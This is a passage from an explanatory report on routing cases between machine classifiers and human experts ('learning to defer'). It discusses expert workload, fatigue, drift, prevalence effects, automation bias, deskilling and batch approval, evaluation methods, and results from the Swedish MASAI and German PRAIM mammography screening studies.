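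Limits on each person's workload also prevent a router from sending everything to the best expert. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on pathology slides with three experts, who were right on 91%, 87% and 99% of images, and a classifier that decided a quarter of the cases. Without limits, the best expert received 46% of all images and the system was 97.4% accurate. With an even split among the experts, it was 96.4% accurate.

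Splitting the work evenly instead of overloading one expert raised the error rate from 2.6% to 3.6%, about two-fifths more errors. The researchers call this difference small and recommend even workloads, but a hospital might disagree. Their better argument is that the experiment held the best expert's accuracy fixed, and nobody knows whether it would stay at 99% if that expert did nearly half of the work.

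### Waiting and fatigue

Daily limits do not help when cases arrive one by one and wait in a queue. The best rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer* compares the expected loss from a wrong machine answer with the total loss from deferring, which includes the expert's reading and the extra waiting it causes, so the threshold for deferring changes with the backlog.

Suppose the expert in the running example reads one case per time slot, and the organisation counts each slot that a case waits as 0.001 of an error. If no new cases arrive, adding a case to a queue of b cases adds b + 1 slots of waiting. Deferring an unusual case, which prevents 0.10 errors, is worthwhile if fewer than about 100 cases are waiting. For an ambiguous case, the limit is about 70. New arrivals lower both limits, because the extra case delays them too. In the paper's tests with language models on medical exam questions, allowing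 for the queue made no difference when experts could answer each deferred question before the next arrived, but reduced the loss when they were slower.

Long sessions can also make experts less accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. Their router accounts for how many cases the expert has already read. The expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up, peaks and then falls towards a floor. In one of their curves, it goes from 90% to 100% and then falls towards 70%.

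Each deferral therefore affects later ones. If the expert in the running example tired until the error rate on ambiguous cases reached 15%, the same as the machine's, deferring more of those cases would not reduce errors. The earlier readings would also have made the expert less accurate on the unusual cases, where the expert's accuracy is needed. The router learns to plan for this by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for each right answer and a penalty when the share of deferred cases leaves a set range. It beat earlier methods on four image datasets at the same levels of coverage.

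The simulated expert's accuracy depended only on the number of cases read, not on the image. It did not recover during a session but recovered fully overnight. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a study of radiology residents that suggests a different recovery pattern. The residents' performance fell over each workday, partly recovered after midday breaks, and recovered less towards the end of the week.

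Mou and colleagues assume no particular curve for how an expert's accuracy changes over time. Their router includes a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case and takes the expert's latest verified result as input. They simulated experts from the records of three people whose accuracy had changed while they labelled 200 photographs each. Their router was right on 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% of photographs, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for one that ignored time.

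Most of this gain came from learning when each person's accuracy tended to fall, since withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the people's real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. But the accuracy curves came from those same 200 answers, so the test doesn't show that a person's accuracy would fall at the same point in another session.

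### Noticing that the picture is out of date

A team can compare the router's predictions about each expert with verified results on deferred cases. If the router predicts that the expert will be wrong on 8% of ambiguous cases, 100 verified ones should contain about eight errors. Fourteen or more would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. Deferring ambiguous cases no longer helps once the expert's true error rate reaches 15%. At that rate, a check of 100 cases would find at least fourteen errors about two times in three, so a team that checks 100 cases every week would probably notice within two weeks.

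The comparison has to be made separately for each kind of case. The expert in the running example makes errors on 4.7% of all cases but on 9% of the 2,000 that are best to defer, because those are harder. A manager who compared the two figures would conclude that the expert had got worse, when only the mix of cases had changed.

Verified results may take months, but a team can get an earlier warning of changes in an expert's accuracy by mixing cases with known answers into the expert's normal work. Spreading these cases across the day makes an afternoon decline visible. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tracking fast changes, such as fatigue, in real time and updating estimates of slow ones, such as growing skill, as evidence accumulates. If experts disagree more often on repeated cases, that is another reason to check, though this alone does not show whose accuracy has changed.

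All of these checks can miss an expert's improvement, because once a router has marked someone as unreliable, it sends that person few cases and collects little evidence of recovery. Mou and colleagues therefore suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. They also warn that a running record of someone's mistakes could be used to monitor individual workers, and recommend using it only for routing.

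## Preparing the experts for the cases they receive

A router usually estimates an expert's accuracy from records made before routing began, when the expert read cases as they arrived and most were ordinary. Once routing starts, the expert reads mostly hard cases, sees a different share of positives, and knows that a machine has passed each case on. All three changes can affect the expert's accuracy on a given case.

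In the running example, suppose routing raises the expert's error rate on the 2,000 ambiguous cases from 8% to 15%, the same as the machine's. The expert then makes 300 errors on them instead of 160, total errors rise from 330 to 470, and having the expert read these cases prevents no errors. If each reading counts as 0.02 of an error, deferral is no longer worthwhile once the expert's error rate reaches 13%. The router keeps deferring these cases because it still uses the recorded rate of 8%.

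A router that predicts accuracy case by case already accounts for deferred cases being harder, but not for the expert doing worse on the same case because of the other cases they are reviewing.

### A different share of positives

Models tend to be least sure about the kinds of case that were rare in their training data, so routers defer those cases more often. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three routing methods on chest X-rays, where 3.2% of the training images showed collapsed lungs. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same share of collapsed lungs as the training images, collapsed lungs would make up 12% to 16% of the deferred images.

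A radiologist should read such images differently. If missing a collapsed lung is as bad as reporting one that isn't there, the radiologist should report one when the evidence is more than (1 − π)/π times as likely with a collapsed lung as without it, where π is the share of patients who have one. This threshold is about 30 when π is 3.2% and about 6 when π is 14%. A radiologist who does not know that the share has risen will demand evidence five times as strong as necessary and miss collapsed lungs.

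However, people adjust to the mix of cases they see. They miss a larger share of targets when targets make up no more than about 10% of what they search through, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found it in laboratories, among newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. They caught a much larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but cleared a much smaller share of the healthy women. The mix may not explain the whole difference, because the study's readers did not see earlier images of the same women.

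The prevalence effect is also a reason to take easy cases away from experts. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal, and suggests that spending most of the day on normal X-rays may make radiologists more likely to miss abnormal ones.

Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite of the prevalence effect, which makes people worse at spotting the rare kind of case. In their experiment, people did worse on whichever kind was common. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 226, who each sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. A router had deferred all the images, and participants got no feedback. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, one saw 90% smooth images and one saw 90% non-smooth. Participants sorted smooth images correctly 62% of the time when 90% of the images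 were smooth, 72% when half were and 79% when 10% were.

The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even split, so after a run of identical answers they doubted their judgement and switched, as students do in multiple-choice tests. The researchers' evidence is that switches after longer runs were more often wrong in the two lopsided groups. But this would happen even if participants had no such expectation. When 90% of images are smooth, a long run is usually a run of "smooth" answers, so the next switch is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. The lower accuracy on the common kind is better evidence, but the participants were novices, and seeing six examples of each kind may itself have led them to expect an even split.

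An organisation therefore can't assume that a change in the mix of cases will shift its experts' errors in a particular direction. It can tell them the actual mix, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, and update that information whenever the router changes.

### Telling experts that the machine deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model had deferred all 80, and the researchers picked them so that the model's guess was right on half. Each person saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions, with or without a note that the model had deferred, and with or without the model's guess.

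Participants were right 58.4% of the time with neither message and 61.9% with only the note about deferral. The researchers believe participants took the note as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder. A router trained on answers from people who got no such note would have slightly underestimated the accuracy of those who did.

Doctors reacted less well in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), which gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients who were short of breath. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and each has its own treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, a randomly chosen group saw all of a model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every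 wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers only the diagnoses on which the system would have withheld its prediction.

| What the clinician saw | Right treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. A router trained on the clinicians' unaided decisions would estimate that they miss 31% of needed treatments, but they miss 42%. The clinicians always saw the unaided cases first, which may explain part of the difference.

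The two experiments probably disagree because their participants saw different information alongside the deferral. In the Serengeti study, the note applied to the whole photograph. The clinicians often saw predictions for some diseases next to a deferral on another, and may have read the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Compared with working without AI, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments, while the others missed 13 points more. The experienced group also included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. Still, practice on deferred cases with known answers seems to be better preparation than ticking a box.

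### Showing or hiding the model's answer

In the Serengeti study, showing people the model's guess lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People moved towards the model's answer more when they were unsure of their own, as they often are on deferred cases. Without the note about deferral, a correct guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

On those figures, showing the model's answer helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. It was right on about 58% of all the images it deferred, so hiding its answer was better. In the running example, the machine is right on 85% of ambiguous cases and 80% of unusual ones, so showing its answer might help. But experts may not react to advice as these volunteers did, so an organisation would need to measure both effects on its own staff.

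Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that showing people the AI's prediction made much less difference. In their online fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people with its prediction in full view, but showing the prediction added a negligible benefit over automating the confident cases alone. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and made less effort when the AI was confident. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring also said that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. An expert who sees the model agree may therefore count the same evidence twice.

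An organisation can also show the model's answer selectively. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. Their system showed the model's score only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's first estimate, and people predicted better than when they always saw the score. Another design shows the model's answer only after the person has given their own. This takes longer, but it gives the router a record of how well the expert does without the model's help.

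An expert can sometimes infer the machine's answer even when it is hidden. If an insurer's one-sided rule lets the machine make confident grants but sends confident refusals to the expert, who then receives a plainly ordinary request, the expert can guess that the machine would have refused it. Also sending the expert some requests that the machine would have granted removes this clue.

### Ordinary cases, time limits and reasons

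Adding ordinary cases also makes the expert's stream easier and brings its mix closer to the one the router learned from. Suppose the organisation adds 1,000 ordinary cases to the 3,000 deferred ones and uses the expert's answers on them. The expert makes 30 errors on these added cases, where the machine would have made 10. The 20 extra errors are worth accepting if the ordinary cases lower the expert's error rate on the ambiguous cases by more than one percentage point. The organisation can avoid the extra errors by keeping the machine's answers, but the expert still spends time reading the cases. In screening for a rare disease, adding ordinary cases also lowers the share of positives, which may make experts miss more of them.

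If a cap on cases per hour cuts the expert's readings from 3,000 to 2,000, total errors rise from 330 to 400. The cap is therefore worthwhile only if, without it, rushing would add more than about 2.3 percentage points to the expert's error rate on all 3,000 cases. The organisation should base the cap on reading times for deferred cases, which take longer than others. Bondi and colleagues assumed 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult photograph and 1 second for an easy one.

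A cap on experts' workload may not prevent their performance from declining over the day, and breaks may matter as much as speed. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

A minimum time per case stops experts from clicking through a queue, but it can't make them read the cases, and it delays those who are quick and accurate. Reading time is also a poor measure of quality. In the mammogram study with added cancers, AI advice cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Radiologists caught 7% fewer of the cancers, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28%. It is therefore better to check a sample of an expert's decisions when their reading times are very short than to enforce a minimum time.

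Written reasons let a supervisor or patient see what the expert relied on, and they can reveal which facts the model lacked. But requiring reasons only for disagreement can do harm. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who believes a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and risks blame if the tool turns out to be right. Asking for a short reason whether or not the expert agrees removes the extra paperwork for disagreeing, but not the risk of blame.

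### Loss of skill

Routing takes ordinary cases away from experts, so experts may get worse at deciding them, and new staff may never learn what they look like. If an expert's error rate on these cases rose from 3% to 6%, nobody would notice while the machine handled them. If the machine then failed and the expert had to decide all 7,000 ordinary cases, the expert would make 420 errors instead of 210.

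*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured skill loss directly. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopy in four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and in 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

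*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used such software. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
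| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so the result doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software later did better than those trained conventionally, but it studied only six doctors.

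These studies tested AI advice, and the doctors still performed every procedure. Under routing, experts lose all practice on ordinary cases but may get more on hard ones. The colonoscopy results can't show which effect matters more. An organisation can find out by giving its experts a few ordinary cases with known answers every month, and giving trainees many more.

### Batch approval

Sometimes an expert approves the machine's suggestions in bulk, and the records then show that a person decided cases the machine actually decided. Knight describes this at large American health insurers in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*. Software queues thousands of recommendations a day, each with a confidence score and a suggested action. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex ones, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records the reviewer's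 name and the time. CureIS Healthcare, a vendor, produced the article, so it is better evidence of how batch approval works than of how common it is.

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a broader criticism in *The Lancet* in June 2026. According to the summary reproduced by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, they argue that human oversight of AI in health care works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", partly because clinicians lack the time and freedom to question the output. They want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The article presents an argument rather than new data on how reviewers behave, but it rightly draws attention to working conditions. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge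 of the system, authority to challenge its outputs, a practical way to intervene, and time to assess the outputs, which a reviewer with a queue of thousands does not have.

Near-total agreement with the machine is one sign of batch approval, and an organisation can work out how much agreement is too much. An expert who agrees with the machine when it is wrong is also wrong, so the expert must make at least as many errors as the machine's errors minus the number of disagreements. On the 3,000 deferred cases in the running example, the machine would make 500 errors and the expert is expected to make 260, which requires the expert to disagree in at least 240 cases (8%). If the expert disagreed in only 30, they made at least 470 errors. The whole system then makes at least 540 errors, compared with 570 for the machine alone, and the organisation has paid for 3,000 expert readings.

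High agreement can also be legitimate. The machine is right about 1,000 of the 1,020 ordinary requests it would refuse, so a careful expert would agree with roughly 95% of those refusals. By contrast, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 AI alerts they received about examinations. An organisation has to compare the experts' agreement rate with the machine's error rate on the same kind of case.

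Short review times are another sign that reviewers aren't checking cases carefully. If someone approves 1,020 refusals in an hour, each gets about 3.5 seconds, too little to open a patient's file. Logs can also record whether the reviewer opened the documents. Never asking for more information is also a warning sign, especially when the evidence conflicts, but a tight deadline, such as California's five business days for health insurers, may also discourage requests.

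The most direct test is to include cases where the suggested answer is known to be wrong. On 100 ambiguous cases like this, an expert who is as accurate as their records indicate should reject most of the suggestions, while someone approving cases in batches will accept nearly all of them. If many reviewers fail, the likely cause is the size of the queue. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* quotes Sri Adusumalli, a health information executive at Penn Medicine, as saying that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are not enough of them. Sending each reviewer fewer cases would help more than reminding them to be careful.

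## Testing whether the combination beats either alone

Once an organisation has trained a router and prepared its experts, it has to find out whether routing reduces errors. Researchers call it complementarity when a machine and an expert together do better than either would alone. Most published evidence of complementarity comes from stored or simulated answers, and the large trials of working systems tested something slightly different.

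### The comparisons an evaluation needs

An evaluation should compare the routed system with the machine alone, the expert alone, and a system that sends the expert the same number of cases at random. The table shows these comparisons for the running example, as well as a comparison with a plain confidence cutoff.

| Who decides | Cases the expert reads | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 570 |
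| Expert alone | 10,000 | 470 |
| Random deferral | 3,000 | 540 |
| Confidence cutoff | 3,000 | 435 |
| Best router | 3,000 | 330 |

Leaving out one of these comparisons can make a poor system look good. Random deferral makes 30 fewer errors than the machine, so a company that compared it only with the machine would report an improvement, even though the expert alone would make 70 fewer errors than random deferral.

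Random deferral also shows how much the choice of cases matters. The best router makes 240 fewer errors than the machine alone. Deferring 3,000 random cases to the more accurate expert accounts for 30 of that reduction. Choosing cases by the machine's confidence adds another 105, and predicting where the expert is better adds the last 105. Only this last gain justifies learning to defer instead of using a simple confidence cutoff.

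The expert-alone system uses more than three times as many readings as the router. An organisation that plans to keep all its experts should therefore also compare the systems using the same amount of expert labour, as Raghu and colleagues did with eye scans. They fixed the total number of doctors' grades and shared them among the images that the algorithm did not decide, so automating half of the images gave each remaining image twice as many grades. In the running example, three experts could read each of the 3,000 deferred cases and decide by majority. If their errors were independent, which is optimistic, the total number of errors would fall to about 134, with 9,000 readings.

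### Why replays flatter routing

Most tests of routing use cases for which researchers already have both the machine's answer and an expert's. The router picks one of the two, and the researchers count how often the chosen answer is wrong. This method needs few resources and harms nobody, but no expert works with the router in place.

A replay assumes that an expert would give the same answer whether or not the router had sent the case. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* includes a version of this assumption, called non-intervention, and gives the example that asking for a forecast does not change the weather. But routing a case to a doctor can change the doctor's accuracy. If routing left the expert in the running example no better than the machine on ambiguous cases, a replay would still report 330 errors, while the system in use would make 470.

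Choices in the analysis can further make the combination look better than it is. Researchers may report whichever method or threshold did best on the test cases. They may also draw the expert's answers from the same people whose votes define the right answer, as Okati and colleagues did.

Missing outcomes can bias a replay the other way. In past cancer screening, doctors examined only the women radiologists had recalled. If a machine flags a woman nobody recalled, researchers often can't tell whether it found a cancer or raised a false alarm, and counting such flags as false alarms makes the machine look worse than it is.

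*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a design that reduces this problem. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If the readers decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. The design produces independent human and AI readings of every scan, and an outcome for some of the women whom only the AI flagged. Because people read every scan, it can't show how radiologists would behave if the AI removed some scans from their list.

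The 2019 study by Raghu and colleagues was also a replay. The algorithm decided some eye scans without a doctor, but no patient's care depended on those decisions. The researchers made the comparison fairer by setting the algorithm's cutoff so that it referred as many patients to specialists as the doctors had. But they tried many ways of dividing the images, so the lowest error rate they found, about 3.5%, is probably a little optimistic.

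They also found that the algorithm made no errors on the 35% of images where it was most certain. When they ranked images by the predicted errors of both the algorithm and the doctors, the error-free share rose to 44%. If this held for new patients, a hospital could automate those images no matter how much worse it considered a machine's error than a doctor's. But the researchers chose these cutoffs after seeing where the errors began, so the algorithm could easily make an error within the same share of a new set of images.

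### Measuring the effect of deferral

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the machine decides and one if the expert does, and the effect of deferral is the difference between them. This effect is hard to measure because an organisation usually sees only one of the two outcomes.

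For deferred cases, an evaluator can often see both the expert's and the machine's decisions, because running the model on a case the expert has already decided costs almost nothing. The average effect of deferring these cases is the share the expert got right minus the share the machine would have got right. In the running example, the expert is right on 91.3% of the 3,000 deferred cases and the machine on 83.3%, so deferring them raises accuracy by 8 percentage points.

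The usual measure, the gain in accuracy over all cases, is the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred, which here is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 points. This is the average benefit across all patients. The 8-point effect means that each reading prevents 0.08 errors on average, which an organisation can compare with the price of a reading.

Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven routing methods and five datasets. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the machine alone, in percentage points, calculated from the effects they reported for the most accurate method on each of four datasets.

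| Data | Expert decides all | Random 10% deferred | Router defers 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 1.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Simulated cases | 9.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Galaxy images | Below 0 | Below 0 | 1.0 |

On the photographs and tweets, deferring a tenth of the cases beat giving them all to the expert, and nearly all of the gain came from choosing the right cases to defer. That is complementarity, though the margin over the expert is only about one point and the results come from replays. On the simulated cases, deferring 10% was far too little, and accuracy peaked when the machine kept between 40% and 50%.

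The galaxy result is uncertain. Deferral had an effect of 9.6 points on the tenth of cases that were deferred, with a p-value of about 0.036. That would usually count as significant, but the researchers required a p-value below about 0.00008 because they were testing hundreds of effects at once. They concluded that deferral would not improve on full automation, but a non-significant result doesn't establish that.

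An average effect can also hide differences between groups. When 20% of chest X-rays were deferred, experts' accuracy on those images was 20.9 percentage points higher than the machine's. The advantage was 26.2 points for male patients, but for female patients it was smaller and not statistically significant at any level of deferral. The researchers concluded that deferral benefited men but not women. A direct test of the difference between the two effects would be better evidence for that, because a small but real effect can fail to reach significance when few patients are measured.

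### Comparing cases close to the threshold

A hospital that hands some of its patients to a model faces a harder problem. It doesn't know what its doctors would have decided for those patients, so it can't compare the two on the same cases. Palomba and colleagues use a method called regression discontinuity, which economists and medical researchers use when a score determines who receives a treatment:

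1. Order the cases by the router's score, which is higher the more the router favours the expert.
2. Find the threshold above which the expert decides.
3. Fit one line to the accuracy of cases just below the threshold, which the machine decided, and another to cases just above it, which the expert decided.
4. Measure the jump between the two lines at the threshold.

Cases just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical apart from who decides them, so the jump in accuracy estimates the effect of deferral at the threshold. Suppose the expert in the running example has time for only 2,000 readings, so the threshold falls among the ambiguous cases. The machine is right on 85% of the cases just below it, and the expert is right on 92% of those just above it. This jump of 7 points means more readings would reduce errors. A jump near zero means moving the threshold slightly would make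 no difference, and a negative jump means the expert is getting cases the machine would handle better.

The simulated data matched this pattern. The jump was about −36 points when the machine kept 20% of the cases, close to zero at 40% and 50%, where accuracy peaked, and about +49 points at 60%. On real data, most jumps were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. One exception was a jump of about 35 points for one deferral method on the tweets, when the machine kept 90% of the cases. Estimating the jump uses only cases near the threshold, so it needs much more data than comparing averages.

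It also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. If a health insurer asked for more documents on every deferred request, the jump would combine the effect of the documents with the effect of the expert. Researchers can sometimes disprove this assumption but can never prove it.

The result applies only at the threshold. The unusual cases in the running example have scores far from a confidence cutoff, so the jump there could be zero while the machine made 200 errors on them. The method also needs the right answers for some cases that the machine decided.

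The framework assumes that the outcome of one case does not depend on which other cases the router defers. This fails when deferred cases tire the experts. The threshold method still has an advantage over a replay because it uses answers that experts gave while working under the router. It can measure their accuracy at the present workload but can't predict it after a large change in the threshold.

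### The Swedish screening trial

The largest randomised test of this kind of system is MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

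The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. They include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the raw counts.

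| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the reduction described in news reports is uncertain. The researchers designed the trial to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly met that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that reading most mammograms once instead of twice did not make screening much worse, but weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

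The increase in cancers found at screening is clearer but harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of these cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of the remaining 65. The others were probably cancers that would have been found at a later screening, or never.

These cancers also affect the share found at screening. If screening in the standard group had found 65 more cancers that would not otherwise have appeared within two years, its share would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9% without preventing any interval cancers. That rise is more than half of the gap between the groups.

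*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the optimistic reading because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers earlier may well help patients, but only longer follow-up can show how many of them would have caused harm. The researchers also say that more follow-up is needed.

MASAI wasn't designed to test learning to defer. The software's score didn't account for how accurate radiologists were on each kind of scan, and no group had its mammograms read by software alone. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of advice. A third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the marks, would have separated them.

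The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the results come from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. Gommers said the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

### The German study and its unread scans

PRAIM, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. Software tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. It rated another 1.5% highly suspicious and showed an alert if a radiologist had judged one of these clear. Two radiologists were responsible for reading each scan, including those tagged normal.

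The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had a better zoom and partly because colleagues used it. As a result, the scans read without AI contained more cancers than they would have under random assignment. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that had a similar chance of being read either way.

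After the correction, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The study didn't follow the women long enough to count interval cancers.

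The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% fewer readings. But screening would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, which radiologists found on scans tagged normal.

That estimate may be too low. Radiologists in the AI group found cancer on 20 of 154,891 normal-tagged scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the group read without the AI software, they found it on 25 of 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the second rate, the AI group would have had about 36. Radiologists may have looked less carefully when they saw the tag and missed some cancers. But they could also choose whether to use the software according to what they saw on the scan, so the two groups of scans may have differed. The gap is also only just larger than chance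 would usually produce. Neither count includes cancers that everyone missed.

Earlier simulations in which radiologists left some scans unread had also looked promising. In one summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the software cleared normal scans and recalled the most suspicious patients without a radiologist, and sent moderately suspicious scans to radiologists. This cut the workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, and any increase in missed cancers compared with radiologists was within the allowed margin. In these simulations, as in PRAIM's calculation, no scans actually went unread.

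Software can also route patients towards more human attention than usual. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, in which software picked out women at high risk of breast cancer after a clear mammogram. Among these women, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower for those who had an additional MRI scan. In Palomba and colleagues' terms, this is the effect of the MRI on the selected women. Measuring how well the software selected them would also require MRI scans for a randomly chosen group.

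### Evidence outside medicine

The fraud detection and content moderation tests described so far used stored or simulated answers. Alves and colleagues simulated all nine fraud analysts, and Bachar and colleagues measured how well a router found a language model's errors but did not test the moderators who would correct them. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had live participants, and the best results came from letting the machine decide the cases it was confident about.

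Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) ran a second test with live participants in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. About 700 people recruited online judged whether a machine had correctly labeled photographs of everyday objects or birds. Accepting the machine's most confident labels and leaving the rest to people was more accurate than relying on the machine or people alone.

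But the "people alone" in this comparison had already seen the machine's label and its confidence, and most had seen an explanation too. They also answered only yes or no to the label and did not have to pick the right bird from the 200 species, so a working system would need another step to correct the errors they caught. The researchers admitted only people who passed a practice test without a mistake, and some workforces would do worse.

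In pricing and lending, there may be no right answer to compare a decision with. A lender that offers a customer a 10% interest rate learns whether the customer accepts and repays, but not what would have happened at 15%. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) trains a router for such decisions on past actions and their results. In tests using real human responses and partly simulated data, the combination earned more than the people or the algorithm alone.

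Evaluating a new policy on such records requires a correction called inverse propensity weighting. The evaluator keeps only the past cases in which the person took the action the new policy would take, and weights each one by 1 divided by the probability of that action. If lenders offered 15% to one in five customers of a certain kind, each customer who got that offer counts five times. The method fails when people always took the same action for some kind of customer, because the records then contain no outcomes for the alternative. Gao and colleagues propose treating such consistent choices as a sign of expertise. This may be right for experienced staff, but it could preserve a shared habit that nobody has tested.

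### Delegation led by people

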